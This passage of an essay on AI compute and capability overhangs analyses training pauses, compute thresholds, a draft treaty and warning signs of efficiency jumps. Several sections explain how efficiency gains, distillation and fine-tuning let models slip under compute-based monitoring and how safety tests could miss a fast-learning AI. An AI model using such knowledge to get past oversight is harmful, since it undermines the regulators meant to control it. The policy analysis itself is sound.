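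Organised attention helped too. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before AI models were much use for such work, 111 of the problems changed from open to solved. Some had been solved years earlier, but nobody had connected the solutions with the list. When companies run a model on thousands of problems, they also find some that were open mostly because few people had tried them. The most-discussed problems can't have stayed open for that reason, so djbinder's count is better evidence of ability than the size of OpenAI's release.

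AI solved obscure problems only months before the Riemann hypothesis, which is a weakness in the threshold explanation. If AI had simply progressed from problems that are easier for people to harder ones, the gap should have been much longer. Either the models improved extremely fast in 2026, or problems that differ greatly in difficulty for people differ much less for AI, which can draw on every branch of mathematics at once and write millions of lines of proof.

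It is also unclear how much any one model contributed. When Astra's first ten results came out in August, the blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that nobody outside OpenAI knew how far it was ahead of the existing Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol models. The companies publish little about their training, so a new method could have been involved. But reasoning training and computer-checked proofs were already in use, both suit mathematics unusually well, and two rival companies got comparable results within months of each other. The results therefore look more like a shared trend reaching a threshold than one laboratory's secret discovery.

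Models have not improved as suddenly at other kinds of work, as they should have if a new general learning algorithm had caused the surge. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores of any models, but neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

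## What do overhangs imply for pausing or regulating AI?

A sudden jump in AI capabilities would leave governments little time to respond, so some people want to pause the training of larger models before one happens. Opponents reply that a pause could cause a jump, because chips would keep improving and accumulating during the pause and developers could use all of them when it ended. Efficiency gains also make it harder to regulate AI by measuring training compute or monitoring data centres, because a model that once needed a huge data centre might later need only a few machines.

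### A two-year pause

Suppose governments cap all training runs at 10^27 FLOP for two years. Each year before the cap, the compute in the largest runs grew fivefold and training methods became three times as efficient, so effective compute grew 15-fold. The cap stops the growth in compute, but better methods still improve the models that developers train below it. When the cap ends, developers can put all the compute that has become available into one run.

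How much that is depends on the chip market. If nothing else changes, the compute available for one run keeps growing fivefold a year. If developers go on using the same share of the world's chips, it might grow 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales recently have. If they freeze their budgets, they gain only from cheaper computing, a factor of about 1.3 a year according to Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. The last three columns are in months of progress at the earlier rate:

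| Compute available for one run | Training methods | Progress during the pause | Leap when it ends | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 5-fold a year | Improve 3-fold a year | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Grows 5-fold a year | Stop improving | 0 | 14 | 10 |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | Improve 3-fold a year | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | Improve 1.7-fold a year | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Grows 1.3-fold a year | Improve 3-fold a year | 10 | 2 | 12 |
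| Grows 1.3-fold a year | Stop improving | 0 | 2 | 22 |

In the first row, AI returns to its old trend with the first big training run after the pause. That run uses 25 times as much compute as any before it, so developers skip the models in between, which might have revealed problems while they were still manageable. A ban on all more capable models would also hold back the gains from better methods, so the jump in the first row would then equal 24 months of progress.

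In every row, AI ends up no further ahead than it would have been without a pause. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* therefore treats the leap as a second-order effect and says people should not assume it outweighs the delay. Anyone who concludes that a pause does harm must also believe that safety researchers learn most from nearly superhuman models, and that the rebound would leave them too little time with those models. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends a view of this kind, in which time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. *AI pause will likely backfire* adds that a pause would confine safety research to weaker models and push other research underground or into countries with looser rules.

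The leap also requires an abrupt end to the pause. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, progress speeds up afterwards only if the policy suddenly ends or someone evades it, and if AI can then largely catch up to where it would have been. Governments could instead raise the cap tenfold each year. In the first row, the largest runs would then take 4.6 years to catch up with the available compute, and overall progress would be only about a quarter faster than before the pause. But a gradual exit works only if the agreement lasts that long, and it could end suddenly if a war started or a country broke the rules.

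### Would chips and research slow down too?

A pause might reduce the demand for chips, since AI is one of the main markets for them. But a cap on training leaves companies free to run the models they already have, and demand for those has been growing fast. Chip production would therefore probably keep growing, though more slowly if investors are paying for data centres in the hope of better models.

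Research into better methods would be even harder to slow this way. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the original experiments. About half would have been possible with eight H100s, or with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no arithmetic to test because they compute the same result more efficiently, though some still needed many chips.

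These figures include only published, successful experiments and leave out many later tests at larger scale. The compute used per innovation has also been growing 2.5-fold a year. Still, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would hardly restrict this research. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that limits on compute might even push researchers towards efficiency gains they would otherwise have ignored, although they couldn't switch immediately. Unless governments also restrict research, the rows in which methods keep improving are more realistic.

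### OpenAI's case for starting early

In February 2023, OpenAI used the overhang argument to explain why it was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than people, as soon as possible. *Planning for AGI and beyond* says many at the company thought the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff. An early start would help partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". As in Sandberg's argument, few chips would be left to run extra copies of the AI.

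OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also suggested that leading developers might one day agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. The pause argument implies that such a limit would also let chips accumulate, unless chip production slowed too.

A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely pointed out that the extra chips would enlarge the overhang Altman had said he wanted to avoid, and asked whether he had changed his mind. *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) quotes Altman's retort that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substack posts predicting failure.

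OpenAI has since secured more computing power than it planned. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says the company had already passed the 10 gigawatts of American data centre capacity it had promised by 2029, and that the only responsible way to meet demand was "to build more compute, faster". The post uses "capability overhang" to mean the productivity gap between people who use AI heavily and everyone else. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company unveiled its own chip for running models.

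OpenAI could argue that chips it uses straight away never form a stockpile. That addresses the worry that unused chips would accumulate during a pause, but a better algorithm could still cause a sudden jump by running on chips already in use. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI came to expect AGI through steady improvements rather than a single breakthrough. If that is right, the stock of chips matters less, and the original reason for hurrying is weaker.

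On the website for their book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call racing ahead to avoid an overhang "suicidal". They think intelligence has threshold effects. The change from chimpanzees to people was gradual, but still too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that at first needed much of the world's computing power might soon design algorithms and chips that make a thousand faster successors possible, so keeping every chip busy would not guarantee a slow takeoff.

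Their other, more basic objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its developers want, and building stronger models sooner doesn't solve that problem. Some of the necessary research has to happen in sequence, so adding many researchers near the end can't replace years of earlier work. This is a good reply to the claim that hurrying is safe, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that an abrupt end to a pause would be dangerous.

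### Did other technologies catch up?

If pauses generally led to leaps, there should be examples in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searches several hundred graphs for cases where an outside event halted progress, the main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and, apart from a record in 1947, didn't seriously resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once record-breakers put them in cars, speeds rose very fast for two years, almost reached the earlier trend, and then stalled again. Few people spent much money on such cars, so nobody had rushed to try a jet engine.

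Other cases fit less well. After Prohibition ended in 1933, Americans drank less alcohol than they had before it began, which doesn't suggest that production had suddenly become much cheaper. Nuclear power got steadily cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules raised costs. Its supporters hope looser rules would cut construction costs tenfold, whereas extending the 1960s trend to the present would imply a millionfold cut.

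AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up after a ban is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, and replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later. Investors and students also move to other fields during a ban, and makers of a technology's main input lose a customer.

Readers of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* disputed both its cases and its conclusion. One proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example, since it restricted warship building while aircraft kept improving. After the treaty system collapsed, the United States expanded its aircraft carrier strength more than eightfold during the Second World War, by the commenter's count. A naval historian replied that the war caused the buildup, and that the country would not have built so many ships in peacetime.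 Another reader argued that engineers have designed several generations of better nuclear reactors that hardly anyone has built. This reader expected that if the rules were relaxed, growth would be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, and faster later.

That delay might be much shorter for AI. A cap on training would leave the data centres running and most of the engineers employed, so a developer could start a bigger run within weeks of the cap being lifted. The historical cases are good evidence that catch-up isn't automatic, but few involve an input that grows as fast as computing power and can be redirected so easily to the paused activity.

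AI Impacts sets aside the case of optical cables, which is more relevant to a new learning algorithm. Progress in these cables slowed, then jumped back to its earlier trend, without any ban. Most earlier generations of cable had needed just one change, but the next generation worked only after engineers made three changes together. A learning algorithm whose parts are useless separately could arrive late and suddenly for the same reason.

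### What happens to compute thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites the EU's AI Act and rules on outbound investment, which set thresholds such as 10^25 FLOP. The advantage is that a regulator can apply such a rule before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

Efficiency gains gradually weaken a limit on training compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need 10^24 in about two years at the low end of that range, or about seven months at the high end. A discovery that made training a hundred times more efficient would reduce the requirement to 10^23 FLOP immediately.

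Regulators can lower the threshold, but they then have to supervise many more developers and harmless models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that treaty inspectors must monitor either a growing amount of hardware or a large amount from the start.

Other techniques make training compute a poor guide to danger even without a new algorithm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, fine-tuning (which typically takes less than 1 percent of pretraining compute) and letting a model think for longer. It also cites Hooker's criticism that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Rules that try to detect powerful models while they are running have a similar weakness. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a monitor that looks for a particular amount of compute will miss an ability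 once that ability needs less compute.

The most detailed attempt to deal with this is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

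At 40 percent of their rated eight-bit speed, 16 H100s would take this long for various runs:

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 50 years |
| The treaty's ban | 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| Byrnes's guess for a brain-like AI | 2 × 10^22 | 18 days |
| The treaty's approval requirement | 10^22 | 9 days |

A limit on chips works well against today's training methods, but a hundredfold efficiency gain would let somebody train the equivalent of GPT-4 on an unmonitored cluster in six months.

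For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable, though they accept that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. If methods improved exactly threefold each year, governments would see the treaty weakening and could adjust it, but a large innovation might come with little warning. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and limit medium-sized training runs to approved methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, which makes such oversight conceivable. It would still be much more intrusive than counting chips, and would work far less well if AI systems could do the research.

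### Who could train a dangerous model?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes considers it only "marginally helpful" for governments to know where the big data centres are and what they are running. He expects that once people know how to build a brain-like AI, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He also thinks the dangerous research happens in small, freely published experiments that governments are very unlikely to regulate.

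Barnett thinks training will remain the best point of control as long as AI develops roughly as it does now. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch even small clusters. They also couldn't confirm that its owner had deleted every copy, because the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte. Barnett therefore wants governments to track chips and prepare monitoring now, so that they can prevent dangerous training.

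Barnett and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to. Barnett agrees that controlling compute would become infeasible if one consumer GPU could train a dangerous model, and Byrnes expects this to become possible. They differ on how likely it is and how soon it would happen. On the middle estimate of the brain's speed, a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, which would occupy the largest unmonitored cluster for two and a half years. A brain-like algorithm that needed this much compute would weaken the draft treaty but not make it useless. People could train such a system in secret within weeks only if Byrnes's much lower estimate is right.

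Monitoring could also help if the first version of a new method was inefficient, as Ryan Greenblatt expects. Its developers would need a large data centre, and inspectors could find out about the method before anyone made it efficient enough to run without one. The time gained would depend on how quickly the method improved afterwards and whether its inventors published it.

### Who gains when less data is needed?

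Better sample efficiency would also change who can build useful AI. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance because it takes less data, and the performance effect is that everyone gets better results from the data they already have.

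The access effect should help newcomers. Under the corrected scaling law, a method that made each token as useful as ten would lower the loss by about 0.60 for a developer with a billion tokens, but by only 0.05 for one with a trillion. Small companies and scientists with little data would see the largest improvements.

Large companies could still gain more money or power. A small improvement is worth more to a company with a billion customers, and it may make a product usable. In an example from Tucker and colleagues, raising a system's reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent lets it complete about ten times as many tasks, on average, before its first failure. If only a data-rich company can reach the reliability that self-driving cars need, better data efficiency could give it the whole market.

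Their model leaves out the cost of computation. Including it would strengthen the case that large companies benefit, because the known ways to make large savings in data take far more training compute. A newcomer who no longer lacks data may therefore lack chips instead.

Greater sample efficiency can both help and harm safety. Criminals need less material for some attacks, and by 2020 one system could already make a deepfake from 32 video frames. Defenders benefit from the same methods, for example to search their own software for weaknesses. Developers could also make better use of human feedback, which is expensive to collect. However, a small dataset is less likely to include rare situations, so a model that does well in testing may fail in unusual conditions.

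### Warning signs

An efficiency jump should first show up as a drop in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Developers could report how much compute each new method needs to match an older model, at several model sizes. A modest advantage that grows with scale, as the transformer's did, would be a stronger warning than a larger one that stays constant. A regulator who saw only finished models would learn of the jump much later.

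Outsiders have weaker clues. One would be a small company matching the leaders with a hundredth of their chips, or an established one cutting its prices sharply without losing money, but either could also result from distillation or a subsidy. Another would be researchers suddenly ceasing to publish on a promising method, though companies already keep so much secret that a change might be hard to notice. Barnett recommends mandatory reports on capabilities and hardware, protection for whistleblowers and possibly inspectors who work permanently at AI companies. The evidence would be in unfinished experiments, which such inspectors could see.

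The clearest sign for sample efficiency would be a system that starts with little relevant knowledge and learns a new skill about as fast as a person. It might master an unfamiliar game in a few thousand key presses, or learn to drive in 30 hours. Like the model Branwen proposes, it might do badly on standard exams and so attract little attention.

Many safety tests would miss a sudden capability jump because of what triggers them. If the law requires tests only above a compute threshold, an efficient model may never have to be tested. Tests before public release come too late if the developer already uses the model for its own research. Byrnes expects no public release before superintelligence, because a small team that needs few chips would have little reason to seek customers and could spend its time improving the system.

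Forecasts from earlier models could fail too. Fine-tuning a weaker model can be used to predict only the abilities that emerge with up to about four times as much compute, far short of a hundredfold gain.

Even a well-timed test is reliable only if the model's abilities stay roughly the same afterwards. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AI would keep learning, so it might fail a hacking test on Monday and pass it by Friday. Evaluators would have to give it study materials, tools and time to practise, then measure how quickly it improved. They would also need a secure environment, because the system could learn the dangerous skill during the test.
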